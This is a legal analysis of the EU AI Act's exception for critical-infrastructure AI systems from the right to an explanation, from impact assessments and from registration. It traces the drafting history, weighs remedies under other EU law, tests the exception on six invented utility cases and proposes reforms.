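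That argument would extend the exception well beyond safety components. If a vendor designed a tool specifically for ranking job applicants at electricity companies, a public grid operator could use it without an assessment, while a city using a similar tool would need one. "Area" is better read as covering only the use that point 2 names, which is use as a safety component. The drafting history supports this reading. The word "area" in Article 27 comes from Parliament's amendments, while the wording of Article 49 comes from the Council, so the difference probably reflects who wrote each article rather than a decision to treat them differently.

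### Where each exception came from

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no right to an explanation and no fundamental rights impact assessment. It required providers to register every Annex III system in the EU database, including those in critical infrastructure.

The exception for registration came from the Council of the European Union. The Council's third compromise text, dated 23 September 2022, extended registration to public authorities that use high-risk systems. Its list of main changes does not mention an exception for infrastructure. In the next version, dated 19 October, the Council exempted critical infrastructure from registration, together with law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. It also exempted real-world tests of such systems from registration in the EU database.

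The October note refers readers to Recital 69 for "further explanations". But in the version sent to ministers in December, which the Council of the European Union adopted as its position, Recital 69 only repeats that authorities using AI in critical infrastructure need not register. That version had no national register either, so these systems would not have had to appear in any register under the Act. The final text added national registration.

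The European Parliament introduced both the impact assessment and the exception to it. Its Amendment 413 of June 2023 required all deployers of Annex III systems to carry out an assessment, except for systems "intended to be used in area 2 of Annex III". It was much more demanding than the assessment in the final Act. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies had to notify stakeholders and give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. Public authorities had to publish a summary. A deployer that could not find a detailed plan to reduce the risks could not use the system.

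Parliament did not make the same exception for the right to an explanation. Amendment 630 gave that right to anyone affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, without limiting the right to systems listed in Annex III. Under Parliament's text, the resident could have asked the gas company why it cut off her supply, provided that the cut-off was a decision that significantly affected her. Another amendment would have required the authority to tell her the outcome of any complaint she made. Parliament was therefore willing to exempt infrastructure operators from an assessment beforehand while still requiring them to explain individual decisions afterwards.

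This changed in the negotiations between Parliament and the Council. The version that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, reproduced in *Article 68c* (2024), excepts systems "listed under point 2". Article 86 was then numbered Article 68c. The exception therefore entered the text between June 2023 and 2 February 2024.

The negotiators do not seem to have treated the exception as a major political question. In November 2023, the Council of the European Union listed twelve issues for the final round of talks, including the impact assessment but not the right to an explanation. When the Council summarised the compromise in January 2024, it described the assessment without mentioning the exception for infrastructure, and it did not mention the right to an explanation.

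### Recorded reasons and likely reasons

The Council's notes give no reason for any of the three exceptions, and Parliament's amendments give none for the exception from the assessment. The recitals of the final Act do not explain the exceptions either. Recital 131 states that infrastructure systems should be registered only at national level, but not why. Recital 171 merely refers to explanations of decisions based on "certain" high-risk systems.

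The Council recorded its reasons for neighbouring rules. It justified the exceptions for law enforcement by saying that the police "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work". It limited the impact assessment mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services because it wanted the assessment to be light and easy to comply with. These reasons show what the negotiators cared about, but neither is about infrastructure, so any reason for the point 2 exception has to be inferred.

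**Security** is the most obvious possible reason. A public list of the AI systems that protect a country's power grid, with their instructions for use, could help someone attack it. The Council also exempted infrastructure in the same sentence as policing and border control, which suggests a concern with secrecy. Security explains the registration exception well, and it could also explain why Parliament exempted infrastructure from an assessment that involved consulting outsiders and publishing a summary.

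Security is a much weaker justification for the exception in Article 86. Telling the resident that pressure in her building's supply pipe fell below a limit at 3:10 a.m. would not help anyone attack the network. Where an explanation would be dangerous, Article 86(2) already allows EU or national law to restrict it. The legislators also chose a less drastic solution for police systems, which providers and public deployers register in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. People affected by those systems can still request an explanation unless another law prevents it.

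**The nature of the systems** is another possible reason for the exception, but it doesn't justify it. A leak detector assesses a pipe, not a person, so a right concerning individual decisions may seem out of place. However, Article 86 applies only when a decision significantly affects the person asking for an explanation. If an infrastructure system never leads to such a decision, nobody has the right anyway and the exception is unnecessary. The exception matters only when a system does lead to such a decision, and then this reason no longer holds.

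**Cost and speed** may have mattered too. Operators of essential services already have duties under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and EU cybersecurity law, and an assessment under Article 27 could delay the installation of equipment that saves lives. This is a reasonable argument for limiting Article 27, but a shorter assessment or an exception for emergencies could address the concern just as well as a complete exemption. It is a weak argument for limiting Article 86, because an explanation comes after the decision and causes no delay.

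Since none of these reasons fits Article 86 well, the negotiators may have copied the exception from the other two articles for consistency. The timing and the similar wording support that guess but do not prove it.

### What the Act still requires

The point 2 exception leaves the other duties for high-risk systems in place. If the leak detector is new enough for the Act to cover it, its provider must still manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights under Article 9, build in logging and human oversight under Articles 12 and 14, and report serious incidents under Article 73. The gas company keeps its duties as a deployer under Article 26, including any duty to inform people. The resident can still complain under Article 85, and public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents under Article 77.

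Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, describe the provider's risk management and the deployer's assessment as distinct but complementary. For critical infrastructure, only the provider's risk management remains. The provider can estimate how often its detector will falsely report a leak, but it does not know that one of the buildings on this network is a care home, or that the company has a single repair team at weekends. Article 27 would have required a company that provides a public service to consider such facts in its assessment, and nothing else in the Act clearly does.

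Because of the logging and oversight duties, the company will usually hold most of the facts needed for an explanation. Its logs should show when the detector inferred a leak, and its staff have to be able to interpret that output. But these duties serve the safe operation of the network, and the articles that impose them give the resident no right to see the logs or question the staff.

Incident reporting depends on how much harm a failure causes. Under the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

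- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Four days without heating in one building is unlikely to qualify as a serious incident on its own, because the disruption is local and the gas comes back. If an elderly neighbour ends up in hospital with hypothermia, the provider probably has to report the incident, normally within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten days if she dies. The report goes to the authority, and Article 73 does not require anyone to send her family a copy.

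Article 77 could help an equality body uncover a pattern of unequal treatment. Suppose the detector cuts off gas three times as often in a district where many Roma families live, because the old pipes there produce misleading readings. The body could ask for the technical documentation and the provider's risk management records. It could not obtain a fundamental rights impact assessment, because the company never had to make one. The documents that do exist may be hard to use. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* called for revising EU guidance on Article 77 so that bodies like the commission could obtain, understand and use such documents promptly.

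### Remedies outside the Act

The exception limits only the right that the AI Act creates. Article 2(9), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, does not affect other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety. The GDPR still applies where an infrastructure system uses personal data. Four other areas of law can help some of the people Article 86 leaves out.

| Law | Who can use it | Against whom | Does it yield an explanation? |
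|---|---|---|---|
| **Electricity Directive (EU) 2019/944** | Customers, and others with a complaint about a network operator | Suppliers and network operators | Sometimes, in the regulator's decision on a complaint |
| **Duty to give reasons** | Usually the person to whom a decision is addressed | Public bodies | Yes, of the decision, but not necessarily of the AI system's role |
| **Environmental Information Directive 2003/4/EC** | Anyone | Public authorities, including some utilities | No, only information that already exists |
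| **Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853** | People who claim compensation in court for injury or damage | Manufacturers and certain other businesses | It yields evidence, which a court can order the defendant to present clearly |

#### Disconnection and complaints about network operators

EU electricity law protects customers mainly against disconnection for debt. Article 28a of the Electricity Directive, added in 2024, requires member states to fully protect vulnerable and energy-poor customers from disconnection, for example by prohibiting it. Under Article 10, suppliers must tell households about alternatives, such as a payment plan, well before any planned disconnection. A customer in arrears therefore usually knows why she is about to lose her supply. These rules offer little to someone whom an AI safety system disconnects within seconds to keep the grid stable, because that disconnection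 is unplanned and unrelated to unpaid bills.

Article 60 is more useful to her. Anyone with a complaint about a network operator's obligations under the directive can take it to the national energy regulator, which normally has to decide within two months and must give full reasons. If the operator's system repeatedly disconnects one neighbourhood but not the next, the customer can argue that the operator has broken its duty not to discriminate between network users.

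The Court of Justice's 2020 decision in *Crown Van Gelder* shows that the procedure can cover a blackout. A Dutch paper manufacturer lost power for several hours in 2015 after a failure at a high-voltage substation, and asked the regulator to find that the national grid operator had not done enough to prevent it. The regulator rejected the complaint because the factory was connected to a regional network and not directly to the national grid. The Court held that the regulator could not refuse to deal with the complaint on that ground.

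The regulator's reasons need not include the explanation that Article 86 would have required. The regulator decides whether the operator met its legal obligations, and it could clear the operator without finding out why the AI system selected a particular street. Still, the customer gets a reasoned decision from an independent body by a deadline, which Article 86 would not guarantee even without the exception. EU gas law has a similar complaints procedure, which the resident could use against the network operator that cut off her gas.

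#### Public bodies' duty to give reasons

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own institutions, but not national authorities, to give reasons for their decisions. National authorities have a similar duty under the general principles of EU law when they apply EU law. In *Heylens* (1987), for instance, the Court of Justice held that someone whose foreign diploma the French authorities had refused to recognise must be able to learn why, so that he could decide whether to go to court. In purely national matters, the duty depends on national law.

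The duty works well if a public body addresses a decision to a particular person. Suppose a municipal water authority uses AI to detect contamination and orders a café to stop using its tap water. The owner can normally demand the facts and the legal basis for the order. If the only evidence was an alarm from the AI system, the authority would have to say so, because its reasons would otherwise be incomplete. But it might not have to explain why the system raised the alarm.

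Many infrastructure decisions do not take this form. A gas or electricity company usually deals with its customers under a contract, even if a city owns it, so cutting off a building may not be an administrative decision. German law treats traffic signs as general orders to all road users, and Section 39 of its Administrative Procedure Act requires no statement of reasons for publicly announced general orders. It also requires none for decisions that an authority issues with automatic equipment, if the circumstances do not call for any. If an AI traffic system sends a driver on a long detour, the driver is therefore unlikely to get reasons under Section 39.

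#### Access to environmental information

Under Directive 2003/4/EC, anyone can request environmental information from a public authority without having to show a legal interest in it. The authority normally has one month to answer, or two if the request is large and complex. The directive covers the state of air, water and soil, releases into the environment and measures that affect them, so it is more useful for water supply than for most other infrastructure. If an AI system shuts off a town's drinking water, residents could ask for the measurements that led to the shutdown and any report on it.

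A private utility can count as a public authority. In *Fish Legal* (2013), the Court of Justice considered requests to English water companies for information about sewage discharges and other matters. It held that such companies count as public authorities if national law entrusts them with services of public interest and gives them powers that ordinary companies do not have. An English tribunal later decided that the water companies had such powers, including compulsory purchase.

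The resident could try the same argument against the gas company. A methane leak is a release into the environment, so readings that indicate one are arguably environmental information. But she would first have to show that the company has special powers. The company could also refuse if disclosure would harm public security, after weighing that harm against the public interest in disclosure. Even if she succeeds, she gets only what the company already holds. A list of 200 pressure readings may show that there was a fault, but the company does not have to tell her whether it was in the pipe or the sensor.

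#### Evidence in product liability cases

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation if a defective product injures them, damages their private property or destroys their private data. Neither the cold itself nor the cost of a hotel counts as damage, but if the resident's water pipes freeze and burst after the gas cut-off, she could claim for the damage to her property.

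She would normally sue the manufacturer of the leak detector, not the gas company, unless the company made the system itself. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way if the effort is proportionate. This could give her a better account of the detector than a letter under Article 86, because a manufacturer that does not comply risks a presumption under Article 10 that its product was defective.

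The directive is easier to use for a missed leak than for a false alarm. If the detector misses a leak and the building explodes, it has plainly failed to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If it cuts off the gas when there is no leak, the manufacturer will argue that the cut-off was a precaution. The claimant would have to reply that a needless cut-off in January is itself dangerous, which is plausible but harder to prove.

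Electricity is also a product under the directive, so a network operator can be a defendant. In a 2022 dispute between a French company and the grid operator Enedis over damage from excess voltage, the Court of Justice held that an operator that changes the voltage for delivery to customers counts as a producer. The judgment concerned the old directive, but its reasoning should also apply to the new one. If an AI system that regulates voltage causes a surge and destroys a household's refrigerator, the household could sue the grid operator and ask for the system's records. A blackout is different because the operator has supplied no electricity that could be defective.

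## Whether the exception leaves people without an account of infrastructure decisions

To show that the point 2 exception leaves people without an account of decisions about them, a critic needs four premises:

1. Some AI systems in infrastructure lead to decisions that seriously affect identifiable people.
2. Some of those systems fall under point 2 of Annex III.
3. The exception takes away a right to an explanation that these people would otherwise have under Article 86.
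4. No other law gives them an equivalent right.

An equivalent right would let a person obtain an explanation from the operator on request, without a lawsuit. As under Article 86, the explanation would cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If all four premises are true, some people lack such a right, but the argument does not show how many.

### Objections to the four premises

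An electricity company can object that its safety systems make no decisions about people, and this is true of many systems. A system that opens a switch because the load is too high does so regardless of whose homes lose power, and the customers are affected much as they would be by a storm. The objection does not apply to a camera that singles out a man at a fence, or to a load-shedding system that spares homes with registered medical equipment.

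An ordinary cut-off falls between these cases, because the company considers no individual customer but everyone behind the switch loses supply. If a court asks whether the company took anything about a customer into account, it will find no decision about her, since the company did not. If the court instead asks whether she lost something she was personally entitled to, such as gas or electricity under her own contract, it will find that there was a decision about her. The second test fits Article 86 better, because the right depends on how a decision affects a person, not on what the deployer knew about her. But the article's heading refers to "individual decision-making", which favours the first test, and no court has chosen between them.

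A second objection, that point 2 covers hardly any systems that judge people, is largely right. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", so point 2 does not cover the software a utility uses to score and bill its customers. But protecting a network sometimes means acting against particular people, and the draft includes perimeter surveillance in point 2, along with a traffic control system that can give some road users priority over others.

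For years, the exception will often take nothing away, because the exemption for older systems means the people concerned would fail another condition of Article 86 anyway. Utilities tend to keep their equipment for a long time, so a private gas company could run an exempt leak detector well into the 2040s. For newer systems, the exclusion of point 2 deprives a person of the right to an explanation only if she meets all the other conditions of Article 86.

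Other laws fill only part of the gap left by the exception. Where the GDPR gives a right to an explanation, the exception does no harm, because under Article 86(3) the person would have had to rely on the GDPR anyway. The gap remains for decisions that use no personal data and decisions in which an employee played a real part, both of which are common in infrastructure. People affected by these decisions have other remedies, such as a complaint to the energy regulator, but these don't give them an explanation from the operator of what its system did.

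### Six cases

In all six cases, the decision comes after 2 December 2027 and the system is new enough for the Act to cover it. The operators in the first four cases are designated critical entities, as the Commission's draft requires for point 2. The facts are invented unless a source is named.

#### A power cut and a home ventilator

A large power station fails on a January evening. The network operator's AI system disconnects a district of 3,000 households for four hours to keep the grid from collapsing. One resident of the district depends on a ventilator with a two-hour battery.

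The system is high-risk and belongs to point 2 because its purpose is to limit the harm from a grid failure. The Commission's draft lists a similar system that supports decisions on load distribution and shutdowns. A conventional relay that trips when the frequency drops below a fixed value is probably not an AI system, because it infers nothing. The resident would then have no right under the Act, even without the exception.

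Whether the operator made a decision about a man whose electricity was cut off depends on the system's design. If the system has data only on how much electricity each district is using, he has to argue that losing a contracted supply is enough to make the decision one about him. If the contract is in his daughter's name, he must also persuade the court that the decision covers everyone in the household, a sensible interpretation that the court might not accept.

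Suppose instead that the system checks a register of customers with medical equipment and weighs them against the load it has to shed. It now takes him into account, and he might want to know whether his entry was missing or given too little weight. The register contains health data, which Article 22(4) of the GDPR allows in solely automated decisions only with safeguards and either explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest. If the disconnection was automatic, he can demand an explanation under the GDPR. If an engineer in the control room reviewed the proposal and chose the district herself, her involvement normally removes that right, and the exception blocks Article 86 as well.

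Two blackouts in 2025 show how much can be at stake, although no AI system is known to have chosen whom to disconnect in either. On 28 April, an overvoltage cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, for about ten hours in most areas. At least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal may have died as a result, for example from candle fires or generator fumes. The blackout in Chile that February, which affected more than 90% of the population, is closer to the invented case because protection systems themselves malfunctioned and disconnected a high-voltage line.

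#### A gas leak that was not there

The resident from the earlier sections lives in a building with twelve flats. The leak detector is a high-risk system listed in point 2 of Annex III. At 3:10 a.m. it infers a leak and closes the valve.

The company can say that closing the valve was a decision about a pipe, but it will find that harder to say about keeping the valve closed. In the morning an engineer inspects the building and finds no gas, but she leaves the valve closed because the detector still reports a leak. She has now decided, based on that output, that twelve known customers will go without heating. Without the exception, the resident would have a good case for an explanation of her decision and a fair case for an explanation of the decision to close the valve.

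What Article 86 covers also depends on the reason for the delay. If the gas stayed off for four days because the company had only one repair team, the delay did not result from the detector's output. Article 86 would then cover the cut-off but not the delay, even though the delay may be what angers the resident most.

The GDPR does not give the customer a right to pressure readings from a shared pipe. If the detector also used readings from her own smart meter, she can ask for those, because they are personal data. She is entitled to an explanation of the logic only if the cut-off was automatic and depended on her meter readings. Otherwise, she can complain to the energy regulator about the network operator.

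#### Lorries in a residential street

A city's AI system controls traffic lights and electronic signs. Whenever the ring road is full, the system sends lorries down the same residential street, sometimes 400 in a day. The people who live there sleep badly and no longer let their children cycle to school.

Because the system controls the lights directly, it is high-risk and in point 2. A purely advisory tool would be neither.

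Either way, the residents are unlikely to be subject to a decision. The system makes thousands of small adjustments, none of which concerns them, and they have no individual entitlement to a quiet street that an adjustment could take away. If the city council made the diversion permanent, the residents might be able to challenge it under national law, but it would still be a general measure. A self-employed haulier whose lorry the system always keeps waiting has a better claim to be subject to a decision, but he would struggle to show that a few minutes at a red light affect him significantly.

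Deleting the exception from Article 86 would therefore not help the residents. They lose more from the parallel exception in Article 27. Without that exception, the city would have had to assess before first use which groups the system was likely to affect, and people living along the possible diversion routes would be an obvious group. An assessment suits this kind of harm better than an explanation because the damage comes from a pattern of decisions rather than any single one. The residents can still ask the city for noise and air-quality measurements under the rules on environmental information.

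#### A walker at the substation fence

A man stands beside the fence of an electricity substation for twenty minutes, photographing a kestrel. An AI camera system flags his behaviour as possible reconnaissance. A guard watches the clip and reports him to the police, who question him at home and keep a record.

The Commission's draft puts this kind of perimeter surveillance in point 2. No other entry in Annex III clearly covers it. The system did not identify him by his face, so the entry on remote biometric identification does not apply. Most of the law enforcement entries cover systems for the police or for bodies acting on their behalf. In the draft, "on behalf of" refers to private entities to which an authority has outsourced its activities, which does not include a company guarding its own fence.

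The guard works for the company and reported this man because the system had flagged him, so the company clearly made a decision about a person. The company could argue that the report had little effect and that any serious consequences came from the police. That argument may succeed if two officers merely asked him what he was doing. It is less convincing if they searched his home, since a report of suspected sabotage is meant to make the police act.

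Under the GDPR, he can ask for the footage while the company still has it, but he cannot normally demand an explanation of the system's logic, because the guard reviewed the clip. Directive (EU) 2016/680, which governs data protection in policing, gives him a right of access to the police record, though national law can restrict that right to protect an investigation. The right does not extend to the logic of an automated system, especially one that belongs to someone else. He might therefore get the video of himself watching a bird without learning why the software classed him as a threat.

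Secrecy is easier to justify in this case than in the other five. Explaining that standing still for more than fifteen minutes triggers an alarm would help a saboteur. But the company could give a less detailed explanation, for instance that the system reacted to how long the man stayed and that a guard then judged the clip for herself. If even this were dangerous, a law could restrict the right under Article 86(2).

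#### A customer suspected of tampering with her meter

An electricity supplier uses an AI model to look for theft. The model flags a household whose consumption has fallen by 60%. An inspector finds a scratched seal on the meter, and the supplier has the household disconnected. In fact, consumption had fallen because two grown-up children moved out, and the scratch was already there when the family moved in.

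This is a serious decision about a person, but the model is not high-risk. Point 2 does not cover it because it protects the supplier's revenue rather than the network. The entry on creditworthiness does not cover it either, because the model does not assess whether the customer is able and willing to pay. That entry also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

If a public body used the same model to withdraw a subsidy of €30 a month towards the family's electricity, they could ask for an explanation under Article 86, which they cannot do when the electricity itself is cut off. The subsidy is covered because the Commission's draft counts benefits that help people to pay for energy and water as essential public assistance.

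A vendor could change the classification by changing the product's purpose. Bypassing a meter can cause fires and electric shocks, so a model meant to find dangerous connections might be a safety component. The customer would still have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the system would then fall under point 2 and the exception would apply.

The customer has to rely on the GDPR and energy law. If the supplier disconnects nearly everyone the model flags, the flag may count as an automated decision that the supplier must explain. If the inspector decided independently, she can obtain her consumption data and any score, but not an explanation of how the model analysed the data. EU electricity law also gives her access to out-of-court dispute settlement, where she can contest the accusation.

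Utilities already use such models. The Hitavada's *MSEDCL detects over 28,000 power theft cases in 3 months* (2026) reports that the state electricity distributor in Maharashtra, India, combines inspections by 190 squads with a model that continuously analyses more than 50 criteria, including past consumption, sudden rises or falls in demand and signs of meter tampering. The distributor found 27,964 cases of theft in three months, worth 662.8 million rupees. These figures cover only successful detections and do not show how many honest customers the model flagged or whether any of them lost their supply. They are evidence that the technique is used on a large scale, but not that it has produced a case like this one.

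#### A deposit after a credit score

A new customer applies for electricity. The supplier obtains an AI credit score and demands a deposit of €600 before it will connect her.

The scoring system is high-risk under the entry on creditworthiness, not point 2. The Commission's draft names electricity among the essential services that the entry protects, and suggests gas and water as further examples. Its definition of creditworthiness includes paying for services, so the customer does not need to be applying for a loan. A supplier could try to avoid the high-risk classification by using a second tool that only converts a score into an amount. The draft excludes systems meant only for pricing, even if they rely on credit data, but includes systems that assess creditworthiness and set the price in one process. It is debatable whether a deposit is a price, but the system that produced the score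 remains high-risk either way.

A €20 deposit would probably not affect her significantly, but a €600 deposit amounts to a refusal if she has no savings. In that case, she can ask for an explanation under the GDPR if the demand was automatic, or under Article 86 if an employee at the supplier made the decision and the supplier counts as the system's deployer.

A real case closely resembles this one. In October 2023 an Austrian man applied for energy through an agent. According to the Datenschutzbehörde's *Bescheid* (2025), a decision by Austria's data protection authority, the supplier welcomed him as a customer and rejected him on credit grounds within the same minute. He said his score from the credit agency KSV1870 was 403. Higher scores are worse, and the authority inferred from one of the supplier's letters that the company automatically rejected anyone with 400 or more. When he objected,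 the credit agency reviewed his score by hand and improved it.

The supplier argued that the refusal had not significantly affected the customer because he had found another supplier. The Datenschutzbehörde disagreed, because he had spent time and money and ended up with a less favourable contract, and because the cancelled contract was for a basic need. Article 86 uses the same test of significance as the GDPR, so this reasoning also supports the premise that decisions about energy can seriously affect people. However, a national authority's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

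The authority nevertheless held that the supplier was allowed to automate the refusal. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Spending 30 minutes on each would take at least 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees, which the authority considered unreasonable. The credit agency had no such justification, because it had no contract with the man and neither his consent nor a law authorised its scoring.

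The authority ordered both companies to tell him within four weeks which of his data went into the score, what mathematical and statistical principles were used, how much each input mattered and what consequences the score could have, all in terms that an average person can understand. noyb (2025), the data protection organisation that represented him, presents the decision as a win but leaves out of its summary the finding that the supplier's own refusal was lawful. noyb notes that the decision was not yet final and that it expected the companies to appeal.

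The order matters because companies in this position tend to hold each other responsible for the decision. In an earlier Austrian case that noyb describes, an electricity supplier gave a low score from the credit agency CRIF as its only reason for refusing a customer. CRIF replied that it had not carried out a credit assessment and that the decision was the supplier's alone. The customer with the score of 403 did obtain an order, but only in September 2025, 21 months after he first asked the supplier for information in December 2023.

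#### The cases without a known match

No published incident appears to match the gas leak, the lorries or the walker at the fence, so there seems to be no documented support for the claim that the exception already causes widespread harm. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that such things do not happen, however. The main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027, and even then providers would not have to report most of these cases because they would not be serious enough. People also seldom complain about an AI system that they do not know exists. The Austrian customer could tell that something automatic had happened because the rejection came within a minute, but someone whose gas stops at night has no such clue.

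### What blocks the explanation in each case

A person can fail to get an explanation under Article 86 because the AI system falls under the exception for critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III), because Annex III does not list the system, or because there was no decision about her.

| Case | High-risk? | In point 2? | Decision about a person? | Other rights | What blocks Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
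| **Power cut and ventilator** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system weighed individual customers; otherwise disputed | GDPR, if automatic and based on personal data; complaint to the regulator | The exception, and possibly the lack of a decision about him |
| **False gas leak** | Yes | Yes | Probably | Complaint to the regulator; access to her own meter data | The exception, unless a court sees only a decision about a pipe |
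| **Lorries in a street** | Yes, if the system controls the lights | Yes, on the same condition | No | Environmental information; national law | The lack of a decision about the residents; the exception is a second obstacle |
| **Walker at the fence** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the report had serious consequences | Access to the footage; limited access to police data | The exception |
| **Suspected tampering** | No | No | Yes | GDPR, if the flag was decisive; dispute settlement | The narrow list |
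| **Deposit after a score** | Yes | No | Yes, if the deposit is large | GDPR, if automatic | Nothing, if an employee of the deployer decided; otherwise the GDPR normally takes over |

The exception most clearly affects the walker. Without it, he would meet every condition in Article 86, provided the report had serious consequences for him. Removing the exception would not help the customer accused of tampering, because her supplier's model is not on the list. The residents of the street face two obstacles, and they would need both removed to get an explanation.

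If losing a contracted supply counts as a decision about the customer, the exception is what prevents gas and electricity customers from getting an explanation. If it does not, the exception matters only where the operator selected particular people, as with the medical register.

The operator's size can also affect whether the exception is the reason someone gets no explanation. If the gas company were too small for its government to designate it as a critical entity, the leak detector would not be high-risk on the Commission's reading. The resident would still get no explanation, but because the list of high-risk systems is narrow, not because of the exception. The same would apply to the walker if the fence belonged to a small, undesignated solar park.

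Six invented cases cannot show how often each obstacle arises. The few available figures suggest that commercial decisions are numerous. One Austrian supplier handles thousands of applications a month, and one Indian distributor found nearly 28,000 cases of theft in a quarter. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for AI systems that cut off supplies for safety reasons. More people probably lose an explanation because Annex III does not list the fraud model that flagged them than because of the point 2 exception, though this is unproven.

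The four premises hold only for a small group of people, those whom a new safety system affects individually and whom the GDPR does not help, either because the system used no personal data or because an employee made the final decision. The walker belongs to this group if the report had serious consequences for him. The resident without gas probably does too, but only a court can settle whether the company made a decision about her or about a pipe.

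## How the law could be changed or supplemented

Only the European Parliament and the Council can amend Article 86, and normally only after the Commission has proposed a change. They can act quickly. They adopted the last amendments to the AI Act on 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025. The Commission can change the list in Annex III on its own, within limits, and member states and operators can take some steps without waiting for the EU.

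### Deleting the exception or narrowing it

The simplest change is to delete the words in Article 86 that exclude systems listed under point 2 of Annex III. The walker at the substation fence could then ask the electricity company why its cameras flagged him. The resident without gas would have a good case for asking why the engineer left the valve closed.

Deleting the exception for critical infrastructure would not help the people in the street full of lorries or the customer accused of tampering, because other conditions of Article 86 exclude them. The exemption for older systems would also remain.

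If the exception for critical infrastructure were deleted, an operator could keep sensitive details secret only if EU or national law made an exception under Article 86(2). Countries without a suitable law would need to pass one in time, and the rules could differ widely between countries.

Parliament and the Council could instead narrow the exception so that an operator may withhold information only if disclosing it would endanger the infrastructure. The gas company would have to tell the resident that the detector reported a leak at 3:10 a.m., and that the engineer found no gas but left the valve closed because the detector still reported a leak. The company could withhold the positions of its sensors and the exact pressure that triggers a cut-off.

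This version is weak because it lets the company decide what is dangerous, and the company may have other reasons to say little, such as an impending claim for damages. The Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets would work here too: an authority or a court would decide how much the resident may see. With that safeguard, narrowing the exception is better than deleting it, because narrowing would protect sensitive details in every member state from the first day and the resident would lose almost nothing she needs.

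### A confidential impact assessment

Removing the critical infrastructure exception from Article 27 would do more to protect people affected by a city's traffic system, because the city would have to assess the system's impact on their fundamental rights before using it. A gas company would likewise have to consider the residents of a care home on its network.

Legislators would need to add little text to the law to keep such an assessment confidential. The results go to the market surveillance authority, and infrastructure systems are not registered in the EU database, where public bodies normally put a summary. Legislators would only have to decide whether a summary in a national register is public.

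If the assessment were secret, however, residents could not point out that the city had overlooked a school on the diversion route, and the authority that receives the assessment has no power to approve or reject it. A reasonable compromise would be a public summary that named the affected groups and the safeguards but left out the technical details, although neither a secret assessment nor a public summary would give anyone an explanation of a decision.

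### Adding decisions about utility customers to Annex III

Under Article 7, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects.

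If the Commission wants customers to have a right to an explanation when an AI system helps a supplier decide whether to disconnect a household, it would have to add such systems to point 5, which covers access to essential private and public services. If it added them to point 2, the exception would apply and customers would not gain that right.

Article 7 lists criteria for judging the risk, and several support the case of the customer accused of tampering. Her family cannot reasonably opt out of electricity, and the supplier has far more power and knowledge than she does. The Commission must not treat an outcome that harms someone's health as easily reversible, even though reconnecting a house is easy.

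Other criteria favour the supplier. The Commission must consider whether existing EU law already offers effective redress, and customers can already use the GDPR and out-of-court dispute settlement. It must also consider whether such systems have already caused harm or serious concern, and there seems to be little published evidence of this in Europe. Suppliers would add that the legislators deliberately excluded financial fraud detection from the creditworthiness entry. The Commission could reply that its new entry concerns the disconnection, whatever the reason.

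The same method would work badly for the systems in the gas leak and walker examples. Point 2 already lists them, and listing them again under point 5 would leave it unclear whether the exception still applied. A delegated act also may not change the essential elements of a law, and a court might find that the Commission had done so by effectively rewriting Article 86.

### When the Commission has to review the Act

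Article 112 sets the timetable.

| Deadline | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|
| **Every year**, while it has the power to adopt delegated acts | Assess whether the Annex III list needs changing |
| **2 August 2028**, then every four years | Evaluate whether Annex III needs wider or additional areas, and whether supervision needs strengthening |
| **2 August 2029**, then every four years | Report publicly on the whole Act and propose amendments where appropriate |
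| **2 August 2031** | Assess how enforcement has worked |

The Commission could most naturally consider utility customers in its yearly review. Article 112 does not single out the right to an explanation, so the exception itself belongs in the general report of 2029. By then the rules for Annex III systems will have applied for only 20 months, and public authorities' older systems will be exempt for another year. The Commission may therefore find few cases to study.

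The Commission must take account of findings from Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". An energy regulator or a consumer association that kept a record of unexplained cut-offs could supply the missing evidence. The Commission does not have to wait for the 2029 evaluation, because Article 112 requires it to propose amendments whenever necessary, taking into account AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights.

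### What member states can do themselves

Eduardo Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that public authorities may do broader assessments of AI systems than Article 27 requires, and may assess systems for which it requires no assessment. For example, a local authority might worry that an AI spam filter would block emails from people with a psychiatric illness. Spam filters are not high-risk, but he sees nothing in the Act to stop the authority from assessing the filter before using it.

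Gill-Pedro draws on *Keck*, a 1993 ruling on the free movement of goods. The Court of Justice distinguished rules about a product itself, such as its ingredients, from rules about how shops sell it, such as opening hours. Selling rules normally do not restrict trade between member states if they treat domestic and imported goods alike. Gill-Pedro compares a public body's choice of whether to use AI to a selling rule. A vendor may sell a compliant system throughout the EU, but it has no right to make a city use it. The city can therefore examine the system as closely as it likes, provided it doesn't discriminate against foreign vendors.

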